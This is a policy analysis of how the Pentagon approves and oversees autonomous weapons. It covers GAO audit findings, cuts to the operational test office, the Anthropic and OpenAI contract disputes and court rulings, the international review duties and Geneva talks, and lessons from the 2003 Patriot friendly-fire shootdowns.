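The four offices that found no risks may deserve more attention than the six that did, which NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) presents as part of the cause for concern. A careful office should find risks, and the four may run harmless projects or may not have looked hard. The answers about monitoring are more clearly worrying. Before fielding an autonomous weapon, senior officials must verify that the service has a way to notice changes in the environment, the data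 or the weapon's use. Staff who do not know whether anyone will monitor their project could not supply evidence of this. Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, told NPR that some of the projects were at an early stage, which may explain some of the uncertainty.

Czyz also pointed out that the tenets come from a memo, not a binding department instruction. The directive's requirements are firmer for weapons that need senior approval, since three officials must sign off on them. But the same small staff, the Responsible AI Division in the office of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, helps the department with both the tenets and the directive. The division had permission to fill ten positions, including one for an AI ethicist. By February 2026 it had filled three, and officials thought it was unlikely to hire more during a reorganization.

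The council that coordinates responsible AI across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told GAO that they had been busy with other work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Four parts of the department said the council could have helped with problems they had during that time. The council has met since but has no charter, and GAO considers it "at risk of lapsing again". Bot Mutiny adds two complaints from the survey that especially matter for weapons. The Marine Corps could not use the responsible AI tools on classified systems, and the Air Force could not see enough of the data and algorithms in companies' proprietary models. An official who must verify that people can audit a weapon's data sources would face both problems.

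The AI office has also lost some independence. Until August 2025 its head reported directly to the Deputy Secretary. Since then the office has belonged to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, one of the three officials who approve weapons before formal development. The AI chief still has a representative in the working group that prepares reviews, but that representative now works for one of the officials the group advises. The under secretary could pay more attention to the AI specialists at the first review as a result, but the specialists could also be slower to criticize a weapon the under secretary favors.

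GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and address the staff shortage. The department agreed to both in an email. A GAO representative told NPR that it had done neither by October 22, only eight days after the report was published.

An audit of the senior review would need different records. GAO could sample the documents in which programs declare their weapons exempt and compare them with test results and operators' manuals. It could also count the requests that reached the Under Secretary for Policy and check whether the yearly reports to Congress match. Much of that work would be classified, but GAO can give committees the classified findings and publish the rest. Congress would not need a new law to request this audit, since it requested the responsible AI audit through a provision in a committee report.

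### A smaller testing office

The approvers also depend on evidence from the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. The military services run most of the tests but also want the weapons, so a judgment from outside the services is valuable.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test office to shrink from 94 employees to 46. The Washington Times (2025) reports that he also ordered its contractor support to end within seven days, with exceptions allowed, and expected to save more than $300 million a year. Hegseth argued that the office did "redundant, nonessential" work that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of good weapons. Former senior officials said the cuts could speed up fielding but weaken independent oversight, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest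 Broker'*.

The budget has fallen as well. An August letter from Senator Warren's office (2026) cites a 2025 USNI News report that the Pentagon was cutting the office's budget by 80 percent. The Arms Control Association puts the cut in the fiscal 2027 budget request at two-thirds. The figures date from different years and cannot be added together, but either cut would be severe for an office that has to send experts to watch tests.

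The number of weapons programs the office follows has fallen from 251 to 152, according to *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, an article by POGO, a group that campaigns against government waste. The staff shrank even faster, so the number of programs per employee rose from about 2.7 to about 3.3, not counting the lost contractors. Carroll Quade, whom Hegseth chose to lead the smaller office, is more hopeful in DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), writing that the office continued to provide "timely, rigorous, and independent evaluations".

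Which programs left the list matters a good deal for the senior review. If the radar-hunting munition were among them, the Air Force would still have to test it in realistic conditions, and the three officials would still receive the results. But the Air Force, which wanted the munition, would also be the one describing the tests. There might have been nobody from outside the service to watch the munition attack the weather radar, or to ask why the testers tried only two kinds of decoy. The officials could demand an independent assessment before they signed, and the testing office could use its seat in the working group to suggest one.

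GAO has also looked into the cuts. Its *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a letter dated June 30, gave Congress a formal briefing on the office's reorganization. The Senate committee's draft bill would also require the office to ensure that autonomous weapons work as expected against enemies who adapt, and that they are robust enough to minimize failures. Without more staff, the office could do this only by spending less time on each weapon or by dropping other weapons from its list.

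## Do suppliers or international rules limit what the Pentagon may approve?

Suppliers and international rules limit Pentagon officials' choices less than either side of the debate often suggests. A company can refuse to let the military use its product in autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon can buy from another supplier. When one leading AI company refused in 2026, the Pentagon barred its products from defense work. International law forbids weapons that nobody could use lawfully, but no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. In November 2026, governments agreed to start drafting rules, which may not be binding.

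### Anthropic's two exceptions

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. In July 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed many uses, including offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or "lethal autonomous warfare". In the fall of 2025, the department asked to be allowed to use Claude "for all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

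Anthropic's exception for weapons is stricter than Directive 3000.09. If the Air Force wanted Claude to choose targets for the imagined radar-hunting munition, Anthropic's terms would forbid that use even if senior officials had approved the munition at both reviews. The department's wording, "all lawful uses", is looser than the directive. A contract with that wording might permit a weapon that skipped the senior review, because skipping it would break department policy but not necessarily any law.

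Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, negotiated with Emil Michael, who as Under Secretary for Research and Engineering is one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the department's wording. Otherwise, Hegseth said, he would designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of defense work, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were inconsistent, since the first implied that Anthropic endangered national security and the second that it was essential to it.

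Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on March 3.

### Who should decide?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Joel Thayer made the argument more carefully in a statement from the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that supported the government in court. He said a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but cannot expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Unlike a president, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cannot be voted out for making bad decisions about war.

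The argument is most convincing when forces already depend on the product. Michael said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. A commander under missile attack would have little time to make that call.

Amodei agreed that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. On weapons, he mainly argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for this work, given how serious a mistake could be, and he offered to help the department move to another supplier. The senior officials have to make a similar judgment when they verify that a weapon's design minimizes failures, so a manufacturer's warning that a component is not ready is good evidence. But Anthropic also objected on principle, saying that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values",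 and better test results would not resolve that objection.

Anthropic could keep its own product out of a weapon, but this was less than a veto because officials could still approve the same weapon with another company's model. Hegseth said he had many other vendors to choose from. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the company's case in California, found that the limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude, and it could not alter or shut down a model after deployment.

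It is also unclear whether the dispute involved an actual weapon. The Pentagon's chief spokesperson, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons, according to *Anthropic vs. the Pentagon*, a news report from the week of the ultimatum. That is hard to reconcile with the department's spending on drone swarms. If he meant only that the department did not want Claude in such weapons, the dispute was about who sets the terms, not about a planned use.

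### Two courts disagree

The department relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. On August 27, Judge Lin ruled against the designation under the older law, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary". She found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had denied it a proper chance to respond, and had no good evidence that the company would sabotage anything. The day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing that "we are very close here".

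Her ruling gave Anthropic no say over weapons. She stressed that the department was free to choose another supplier, which it was already doing. A government lawyer said the department intended to finish removing Anthropic's products by September 30, according to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*.

In the other case, the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia ruled 2–1 on September 25 that the Pentagon could exclude Claude under a 2018 law on supply chain security. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the law covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product so that it fails to perform a function, whatever their motive. Anthropic had no remote "kill switch", but it shaped Claude's behavior when it trained each new version, and the department could not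 keep using old versions forever.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant to stop deceptive and subversive acts, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government disliked. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Her warning describes how the supplier's limit on autonomous weapons could disappear in practice. If the ruling stands, a company can still refuse to sell AI for these weapons, but it may lose the rest of its defense work. A small firm that sells mostly to the military could not afford that. Anthropic told the California court that the government's measures, if reinstated, could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

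Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors", according to Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider* (2026). Morse wrote on November 20, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. No decision on the request had been made public by early December, so the exclusion remained in force despite Lin's ruling on the other designation.

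### OpenAI's contract cites the directive

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on February 27, the day of Hegseth's announcement, and published parts of it the next day. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines", one of which prohibits using the company's technology to direct autonomous weapons.

The contract language is narrower, barring the department from using OpenAI's system "to independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". But Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgment, which the United States has argued for years is different from control. Read literally, the clause might therefore not stop the department from using OpenAI's system in an autonomous weapon that the senior officials had approved.

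The next sentence of the contract cites the directive by name and date, January 25, 2023, and states that AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems must be rigorously tested in realistic environments before deployment. The published language does not mention the senior review, so keeping all of that language would not preserve the requirement for senior approval.

OpenAI says that even if the policy changes, the department must still use OpenAI's systems in line with the standards that applied at the time of the agreement. Howard and Versweyveld (2026) questioned this within days in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* OpenAI's position is reasonable for testing, because two parties can agree to follow a particular edition of a document, much as a construction contract can cite the 2023 edition of a safety code. But the reference to "Department policy" on human control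 has no date, and the department's lawyers could argue that it means whatever policy is in force at the time.

If the update that Trump ordered in June weakened the testing rules, OpenAI could argue that the 2023 rules still applied to its models, though not to anyone else's. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the department broke the terms, but it would first have to discover the breach. The two sides could also agree to change the wording, as they had done by March 2 to add language about surveillance.

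The technical limits may restrict the department more than the clause does. OpenAI provides its models only through the cloud, runs its own safety software and has staff with security clearances working with the department. A munition that has lost its radio link cannot reach a model in a data center, so OpenAI's system could not guide the radar-hunting munition through a jammed area.

Cloud deployment alone would not prevent every fully autonomous weapon, although OpenAI says such weapons would require a model on the device itself. The imagined headquarters software that picks targets for a missile battery could run in the cloud, but OpenAI's safety software or staff might catch that use.

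Neither Google nor xAI is known to have published a contract clause that cites the directive. Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum requires "any lawful use" wording in every department contract for AI services, which leaves other suppliers little room to negotiate their own limits.

### The international duty to review new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states have joined the protocol. The United States signed it but never ratified it, so Article 36 does not bind the Pentagon.

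The United States reviews its weapons anyway, as a matter of policy. The Pentagon has required legal reviews since 1974, three years before the protocol. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, said in a 2006 guide that the duty arguably applies to every state, because a government that has promised not to use illegal weapons needs to check whether its new ones are legal. On the American view, a future Secretary could rewrite the department's review rules, but the department would still have to obey the prohibitions that the lawyers check for.

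Article 36 is a modest limit even on states that have joined the treaty, because each government judges its own weapons and does not have to publish the result. The legal review is also narrower than the senior review. The radar-hunting munition would probably pass the legal review, because a commander could lawfully use it over an empty desert, but senior officials would still have to decide whether it was reliable enough to build.

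The article could affect American weapons indirectly. Britain and Australia have joined the protocol. If either wanted to buy the munition, its lawyers would have to review it, and they might allow it only under conditions the Pentagon had not imposed.

### Senior oversight in the Political Declaration

In February 2023, three weeks after the Pentagon reissued the directive, the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It issued a revised version that November, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. The declaration calls on governments to make sure senior officials effectively and appropriately oversee the development and deployment of military AI in "high-consequence applications", including weapons. It also calls for legal reviews, testing, training and the ability to deactivate systems that behave in unintended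 ways.

The declaration clearly resembles the directive but leaves out nearly everything that makes the senior review demanding. It doesn't specify which officials should oversee a weapon or when, and it doesn't require their approval. The declaration is broader in one respect. Software that recommends targets could count as a high-consequence application, whereas the directive exempts a weapon from senior review if an operator makes the final selection.

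The declaration is not legally binding. A Deputy Secretary who replaced the six signatures with general supervision by one senior official could still claim to be following it. Abandoning oversight completely would be harder to explain to the governments the United States asked to endorse the text.

### The Geneva talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. At a review conference in Geneva on November 21, 2026, its 128 member states agreed to start developing international rules and gave experts two years to draft a text, but left open whether it would be legally binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

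The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to American and Russian opposition. Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) emphasizes that the diplomats failed to agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban. The decision moves the talks from discussion to drafting, but it does not commit anyone to obey what the experts draft.

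Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count of treaty supporters halfway through the conference. But the convention works by consensus, so the United States can block any rule there that would bind its own officials. The 98 states could write a treaty elsewhere, as governments did for antipersonnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States joined neither of those treaties, and a new one would not bind it unless it chose to join. Such a treaty could still make cooperation awkward if an ally had promised not to help anyone use a weapon that the Pentagon had approved.

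For now, the talks do not change what the senior officials may approve. The experts have until late 2028 to finish, and the president has ordered the Pentagon to review the directive every year, so the department could rewrite its rules twice before then.

### Should some weapons be beyond anyone's power to approve?

Supporters of a ban think no approval procedure is good enough for some weapons. Since 2021 the ICRC has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot adequately understand, predict and explain. It would allow others with limits on their targets, area, duration and conditions of use. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement released during the Geneva conference, the ICRC urged states to act at once to preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force.

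This proposal would not necessarily forbid the radar-hunting munition, which attacks equipment and stops after two hours, but the Air Force would have to show that users could predict the munition's behavior well enough. The proposal would outlaw a sentry gun that chose people to shoot without an operator's decision, however well it performed in tests. Under the directive, the senior officials could approve either weapon.

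Part of the case for a ban is practical. Software may fail to recognize that a soldier is wounded or trying to surrender, and it may be hard to hold anyone responsible for an unlawful killing. The moral part does not depend on how often the software makes mistakes. Critics believe that a machine that kills a person for matching a target profile treats a human life as data. They object that no one, including the three officials who approved the gun years earlier, decided that this particular person should die.

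The United States replies that the law of war already bars the Pentagon from approving some weapons. Draft articles it proposed with allies in 2023 would have prohibited autonomous weapons that are indiscriminate by nature or designed to attack civilians. It wants to judge other weapons by how forces use them rather than ban a technology in advance. It argued in 2018 that machines can sometimes strike more accurately than people. A munition that can distinguish a radar vehicle from a bus may kill fewer civilians than artillery fired at the same area, so a broad ban could rule out the safer weapon.

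This is a strong reply to the practical objections, at least for weapons that prove more accurate, but it does not answer the moral one. Opponents, however, also have to explain why a death from an autonomous weapon is worse than a death from a shell fired at soldiers the gunner never saw. They can answer that the gunner chose to attack those soldiers in that place, while the autonomous weapon selected its own target. An American commander might reply that ordering the weapon to search that place was the same kind of choice. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether a decision about a class of targets in an area is also a decision about each person the weapon kills.

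In 2009 the United States joined an international ban on lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, which governments had agreed to in 1995, before armies had put such lasers into wide use. No Pentagon official can therefore lawfully approve one, however well it performs in tests. But few armed forces badly wanted blinding lasers, while several of the most powerful ones want autonomous weapons.

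## What does approval by named officials achieve, and what can it not control?

Approval by named officials records who let a weapon go forward and gives each of three offices the power to stop it. It is most useful before formal development, when refusal wastes the least money and work. Approval controls much less after fielding, because the officials approve a type of weapon, while the harm depends on who uses it, where and how often. The Patriot air defense system, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, shows how small changes made long after a weapon enters service can make it more dangerous.

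### Knowing who is answerable

If an autonomous munition hit the wrong target, it would be hard to say who was responsible. Engineers would have written the recognition software, testers would have chosen the decoys and a commander would have marked the search area, but nobody would have picked the object it struck. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this kind of difficulty "the problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, because so many officials contribute to what a government does that it is hard to hold any one responsible.

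In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, Thompson (2014) argues that governments should name particular people in advance to watch for dangerous flaws in an organization and get them corrected, a remedy that resembles the senior review. If those people neglect the job, everyone knows whom to blame, even when many others contributed to the disaster. Thompson contrasts this with the commission on the September 11 attacks, which deliberately avoided blaming individuals. It wrote that "information was not shared" without identifying who should have shared it, so reformers could not tell which jobs to redesign. If a weapon had been through the senior review, investigators would at least know which officials had reviewed it.

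But Thompson does not think adding such a duty to existing officers' jobs is enough. He wants new offices with precisely defined responsibilities. The directive mostly does what he warns against by giving the duty to under secretaries who have large departments to run. The working group is new, but it cannot approve or refuse anything.

Signatures also lose some of their value with time. A munition approved in 2027 could hit the wrong target in 2037, after all the officials who signed had left their posts. Since the directive does not require officials to record their reasons, investigators might learn who approved the weapon but not what those people knew about it. Thompson also observes that political leaders who publicly "take responsibility" usually suffer few consequences, and that doing so often ends the search for others at fault.

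### Three chances to refuse

Pentagon leaders have turned down an autonomous weapon that passed its tests. After the 1991 Gulf War, the military developed the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS) to hunt mobile missile launchers. It could fly 70 miles, search 62 square miles and attack anything that matched its library of targets. Former deputy defense secretary Bob Work writes in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Center for a New American Security, 2021) that leaders never fielded LOCAAS because they thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially over larger areas and longer flights. A data link would have let operators check its targets, but would have added cost and given the enemy something to attack.

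LOCAAS was much like the imagined radar-hunting munition, so its fate is a good argument for letting senior officials refuse a weapon. But Work places it among weapons that came before the directive, so leaders could already refuse one without a formal review. The directive adds a requirement to consider refusal for every weapon that needs approval, not just those that happen to worry a leader.

Three vetoes are safer than one only if the officials can make different mistakes. If each has a 20 percent chance of missing a serious flaw and their judgments are independent, all three will miss it less than 1 percent of the time. If they all rely on the same misleading test report, the chance that all three miss it probably stays close to 20 percent. The working group prepares one set of papers for all three, so the second case is probably closer to reality unless some of the evidence comes from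 people who don't want the weapon.

Approving officials get much of their evidence from the people who test the weapons. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) describes a test of new Patriot software after the 2003 accidents. MANPRINT is the Army's program for fitting weapons to the people who use them, and Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, took part in the test. It revealed serious problems with training and with how crews controlled the system, but the request to release the software stated that all was well and mostly left those problems out. Hawley had an interest in defending his team's findings, but he was criticizing his own service in one of its own reports.

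The approvers (the under secretaries and the Vice Chairman) and the weapon's sponsors also all serve under the Secretary of Defense, who may badly want the weapon. The overlap grew in the summer of 2026 because the new portfolio manager for unmanned systems reports to the Deputy Secretary, whose orders the under secretaries must also follow. An under secretary can refuse one drone on good evidence, but may find it much harder to refuse a third or fourth when the Secretary and Deputy Secretary have both made fast fielding a priority.

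### Asking before the money is spent

Rejecting a design is much easier than rejecting a finished weapon. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes the usual way of buying weapons as an "irreversible waterfall" in which officials fix the requirements, engineers build the weapon, testers test it and then forces receive it. Most of the serious evaluation happens near the end, when there is little time or money to change the design, so weapons enter service with problems unfixed.

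Hawley's earlier report gives a civilian example of the cost. In the 1990s the Federal Aviation Administration spent more than $3.5 billion on a new air traffic control system, then abandoned it because controllers were reluctant to accept it and tests suggested it might not be reliable enough. Hawley concludes that a flawed basic concept may be impossible to correct later. The senior review before formal development gives officials a chance to catch such a concept while it is still on paper or in a prototype, which is the best-supported argument for having two approvals instead of one.

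Programs often have prototypes before formal development begins, so officials at the first review could learn something useful by asking what happened when ordinary crews used one. Nothing on the directive's list for that review requires such a trial. According to Hawley, specialists in human performance are good at predicting what kinds of mistakes people will make with an automated system, but poor at predicting how many or when. They also give designers better advice once a prototype exists.

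Officials have better evidence when they review a weapon before fielding than they had before development, but they also have more reasons to overlook that evidence. A refusal would waste years of work, commanders may have built the weapon into their plans, and the service may have nothing to replace it with.

### Discouraging weak proposals

A military service that expects hard questions might fix or drop a poor design before asking for approval. This is plausible but almost impossible to check. No weapon had been through the review by 2022, so there are no approved and refused weapons to compare.

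The review reportedly discouraged people, but not necessarily those proposing the most dangerous weapons. A demanding procedure deters sponsors who lack staff, time or patience. A small office with a careful design might give up, while a large program with a deadline and support in Congress carries on. Commenting on the 2023 text in Breaking Defense, Michael Klare said a clear procedure would encourage program managers rather than deter them.

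Published standards would deter weak proposals more selectively. If the department announced, for instance, that it would not approve a munition that hit more than one wrong target in 1,000 attacks, a program manager whose munition hit one wrong target in 20 attacks would know not to apply. Without such a figure, managers have to guess what the officials will accept.

### One approval, ten thousand uses

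The officials approve a weapon before anyone knows how often forces will use it. Suppose, for illustration, that the radar-hunting munition strikes a wrong target in 0.5 percent of engagements. In 100 uses, the expected number of wrong strikes is 0.5, and the chance of at least one is about 39 percent. In 10,000 uses of the same weapon under the same approval, the expected number is 50.

The error rate varies with what else is in the search area. Tests could produce an average of about 0.5 percent if four-fifths of the flights were over empty desert, with an error rate of 0.1 percent, and the rest were along a busy coast, with a rate of 2 percent. The table shows what would happen if commanders then used the munition in only one of those places.

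| Where forces use the munition | Wrong strikes per engagement | Expected in 100 uses | Expected in 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix as in the tests | About 0.5% | 0.5 | 50 |
| Empty desert only | 0.1% | 0.1 | 10 |
| Busy coast only | 2% | 2 | 200 |

A commander's choice of where to use the munition therefore changes the expected harm twentyfold. The officials could limit their approval to the desert, or to the first 500 uses, after which the service would have to return to them with results. The directive permits such limits but does not require them.

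The expected number of errors also doesn't show whether they will be spread out or happen together. A year might pass without a mistake before 30 happen in one night, because every copy of the munition runs the same software. An enemy who learned how to make one copy attack a civilian radar could do the same to hundreds.

Fifty wrong strikes could still be fewer than people would have made. CNAS cites an analysis of the war in Afghanistan in which mistaken identification accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that American forces caused. Human operators made most of those mistakes. An official who refuses a munition because of a 0.5 percent error rate may leave commanders with a worse alternative, such as a larger bomb. So the officials need to compare how the munition and its likely alternatives would perform in the places where forces expect to use the munition.

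### How Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft

The Patriot has two main modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorizes it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which studied the Patriot's performance for the Pentagon, Patriot units in the 2003 invasion of Iraq engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight of those engagements succeeded, and the ninth probably did. But Patriots also destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing the three people aboard them.

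The Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait just before 3 a.m. on March 23, 2003. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming directly at the battery. The battery's equipment queried the aircraft's identification system and got no answer, so the crew fired in self-defense. Britain's inquiry, summarized in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that the crew had followed its rules of engagement. It listed eight contributing factors, five of which concerned the Patriot:

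- The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just the kinds Iraq might have, so they were broad enough to fit a descending jet.
- The rules of engagement were not strong enough to stop a crew from firing at a friendly aircraft that the computer had misclassified.
- The Army had trained crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture.
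- The battery had not loaded one of the two sets of identification codes.

The other three factors were a fault in the Tornado's identification system, the route planners had given the aircraft, and misleading instructions about flying without identification. The fault was probably a loss of power that the cockpit did not display. The inquiry also calls the battery's operation "autonomous" because the battery was working without a proper link to its headquarters, not because it selected its own targets.

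The British inquiry estimated that the crew had about a minute to decide, but Hawley puts the time at less than ten seconds. The inquiry found that waiting would probably have saved the aircraft, because the computer would have reclassified it as its flight path changed.

Commanders then put the Patriot launchers on standby as a safeguard, so that nothing could fire until somebody had taken a second look, but they left the system in automatic mode. In early April, Hawley writes, radar interference created a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He meant them to prepare, but because the system was still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. With no missile to hit, the interceptor's seeker found the F/A-18 instead.

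US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that operators at two batteries and a command center had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to a 2004 news report by Thomas Ricks reprinted by the AI Incident Database. Similarly, three senior officials reading the same test report could all miss the same error.

In the two accidents, Patriots shot down two of about 41,000 coalition flights, or roughly one in 20,000. But American Patriot units fought only 11 engagements, and two of those, or 18 percent, were against friendly aircraft. Friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, so even a very rare mistake about a friendly aircraft could account for a large share of the firings. The officials who review the radar-hunting munition would need to know both how often it attacks the civilian radars it meets and what share of its attacks are on civilian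 radars, because it too might meet far more civilian radars than enemy ones.

### Would Patriot have needed senior approval?

The directive did not exist in 2003, but it would almost certainly have exempted the Patriot from senior review. The weapon is semi-autonomous in semi-automatic mode, and its automatic mode fits the exemption for supervised defense. A lawyer could question whether troops in the field count as an "installation with personnel", which the exemption requires for a static defense, but the department would be very unlikely to deny its main missile defense an exemption on that ground.

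The exemption is based on the assumption that supervision is a real safeguard. The Patriot's design let crews step in and even abort a missile in flight, but Hawley argues that people are very bad at supervising automated systems. They have to stay alert for hours while nothing happens, then understand a confusing situation within seconds. He writes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". The general standards on training and testing still apply to exempt weapons, and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks the testing of those under that office's oversight. But the three approving officials do not have to verify anything about an exempt weapon.

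A review might have helped, because the dangers were already known. Hawley had warned about heavy reliance on automation in air defense in a 1992 paper, and after the accidents a member of the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened". Tests had shown that the Patriot could misclassify aircraft. The Defense Science Board wrote that the military's encrypted identification system had performed poorly in many exercises, and that it was puzzled why nobody had been determined enough to fix it. An Army briefing of July 2003, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), said that too few aircraft had been identified correctly in past exercises and tests. The Army had this information, but nobody was required to address it before the Patriot could be used in war. A review would at least have required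 three officials to ask about these risks before signing a statement about them.

But officials would have had to ask at the right time. When the Patriot entered service in 1984, Army guidance was against using its automatic mode. Officials reviewing the system then would have seen a sensible plan and could reasonably have approved it.

### Changing by degrees

The Patriot system used in 2003 had changed gradually over two decades. Upgrades from 1988 onward let it attack short-range ballistic missiles, which move too fast for a person to manage every step. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles. The Army then grew confident in that mode and cut both crews' training and the experience required of them. Hawley writes that the operators' role changed "by degrees", from controlling the weapon to supervising it, while training and procedures stayed much the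 same.

The directive's rule on modified weapons would cover some of these changes, such as the addition of ballistic missiles as targets, if the weapon needed approval. But the rule does not list shorter training, less experienced crews, or improvised procedures like putting the launchers on standby. Any of these could make an approved weapon more dangerous without requiring a new approval.

Software can change much faster than the Patriot did. If engineers update the radar-hunting munition every week, somebody has to judge 52 times a year whether it still matches what the officials approved. If each update had a 1 percent chance of being a substantial change that nobody recognized as one, the chance of at least one such change would be about 41 percent after a year and 79 percent after three.

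A series of updates can change a weapon substantially even if no single update does. If each weekly update raised the munition's error rate by 2 percent of its previous value, the first would take it from 0.5 percent to 0.51 percent, a difference far too small for any affordable test to detect. After 52 updates, the rate would be about 1.4 percent, and 10,000 uses would produce about 140 wrong strikes instead of 50. Updates may just as easily make a weapon safer, as engineers usually intend, but nobody can tell which is happening by comparing each version only with the last.

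The directive compares a modified weapon with the one that the officials "previously approved", which is a better baseline than last week's version. To apply this standard seriously, a program would keep the approved version and regularly run it and the current version through the same large set of simulated engagements, though the directive does not specifically require this.

The pace of software updates is likely to increase. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, signed guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" at the end of August 2026. If weapons programs start to write software with AI, they may be able to produce updates faster than anyone can judge them.

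### Who takes the blame?

Many signatures can make it harder to hold anyone responsible. The philosophers Braham and van Hees divide Thompson's problem into two kinds of case. In a "responsibility void", several people's actions combine to cause a harm for which none of them is responsible. In "fragmented responsibility", people are responsible for different features of the harm.

If the munition hit a weather radar even though the tests were thorough, the commander had checked the area and the engineers had followed every procedure, there might be nobody to blame. Responsibility could also be split among several people. The research under secretary might have accepted a test plan with no weather radars in it, the acquisition under secretary might have accepted slow corrections to the software, and the commander might have relied on old intelligence. The directive makes responsibility harder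 to assign in such cases because all three approving officials must verify every point on the list, and each might assume that a better-qualified colleague has checked it. Naming one official to answer for each point, while keeping all three vetoes, would reduce that risk.

Thompson offers two ways to find responsible people in such cases. The first is to describe the failure more narrowly. Even when no one can determine who caused a wrong strike, it may be easy to find out who accepted a test plan with no weather radars. The second is to reject some claims of ignorance. Officials can be responsible for a mistake they did not foresee if competent people know that mistakes of that kind are common. After 2003, an official who approved a highly automated weapon without asking whether crews would trust it too much could not reasonably claim that the problem was unforeseeable.

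Blame can also fall on the person nearest to the machine. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes operators who take the blame for a failure even though they had little control over the system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. One example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which early newspaper reports blamed mainly on human error. The operators did make the accident worse, but no instrument in the control room directly showed them the level of the cooling water.

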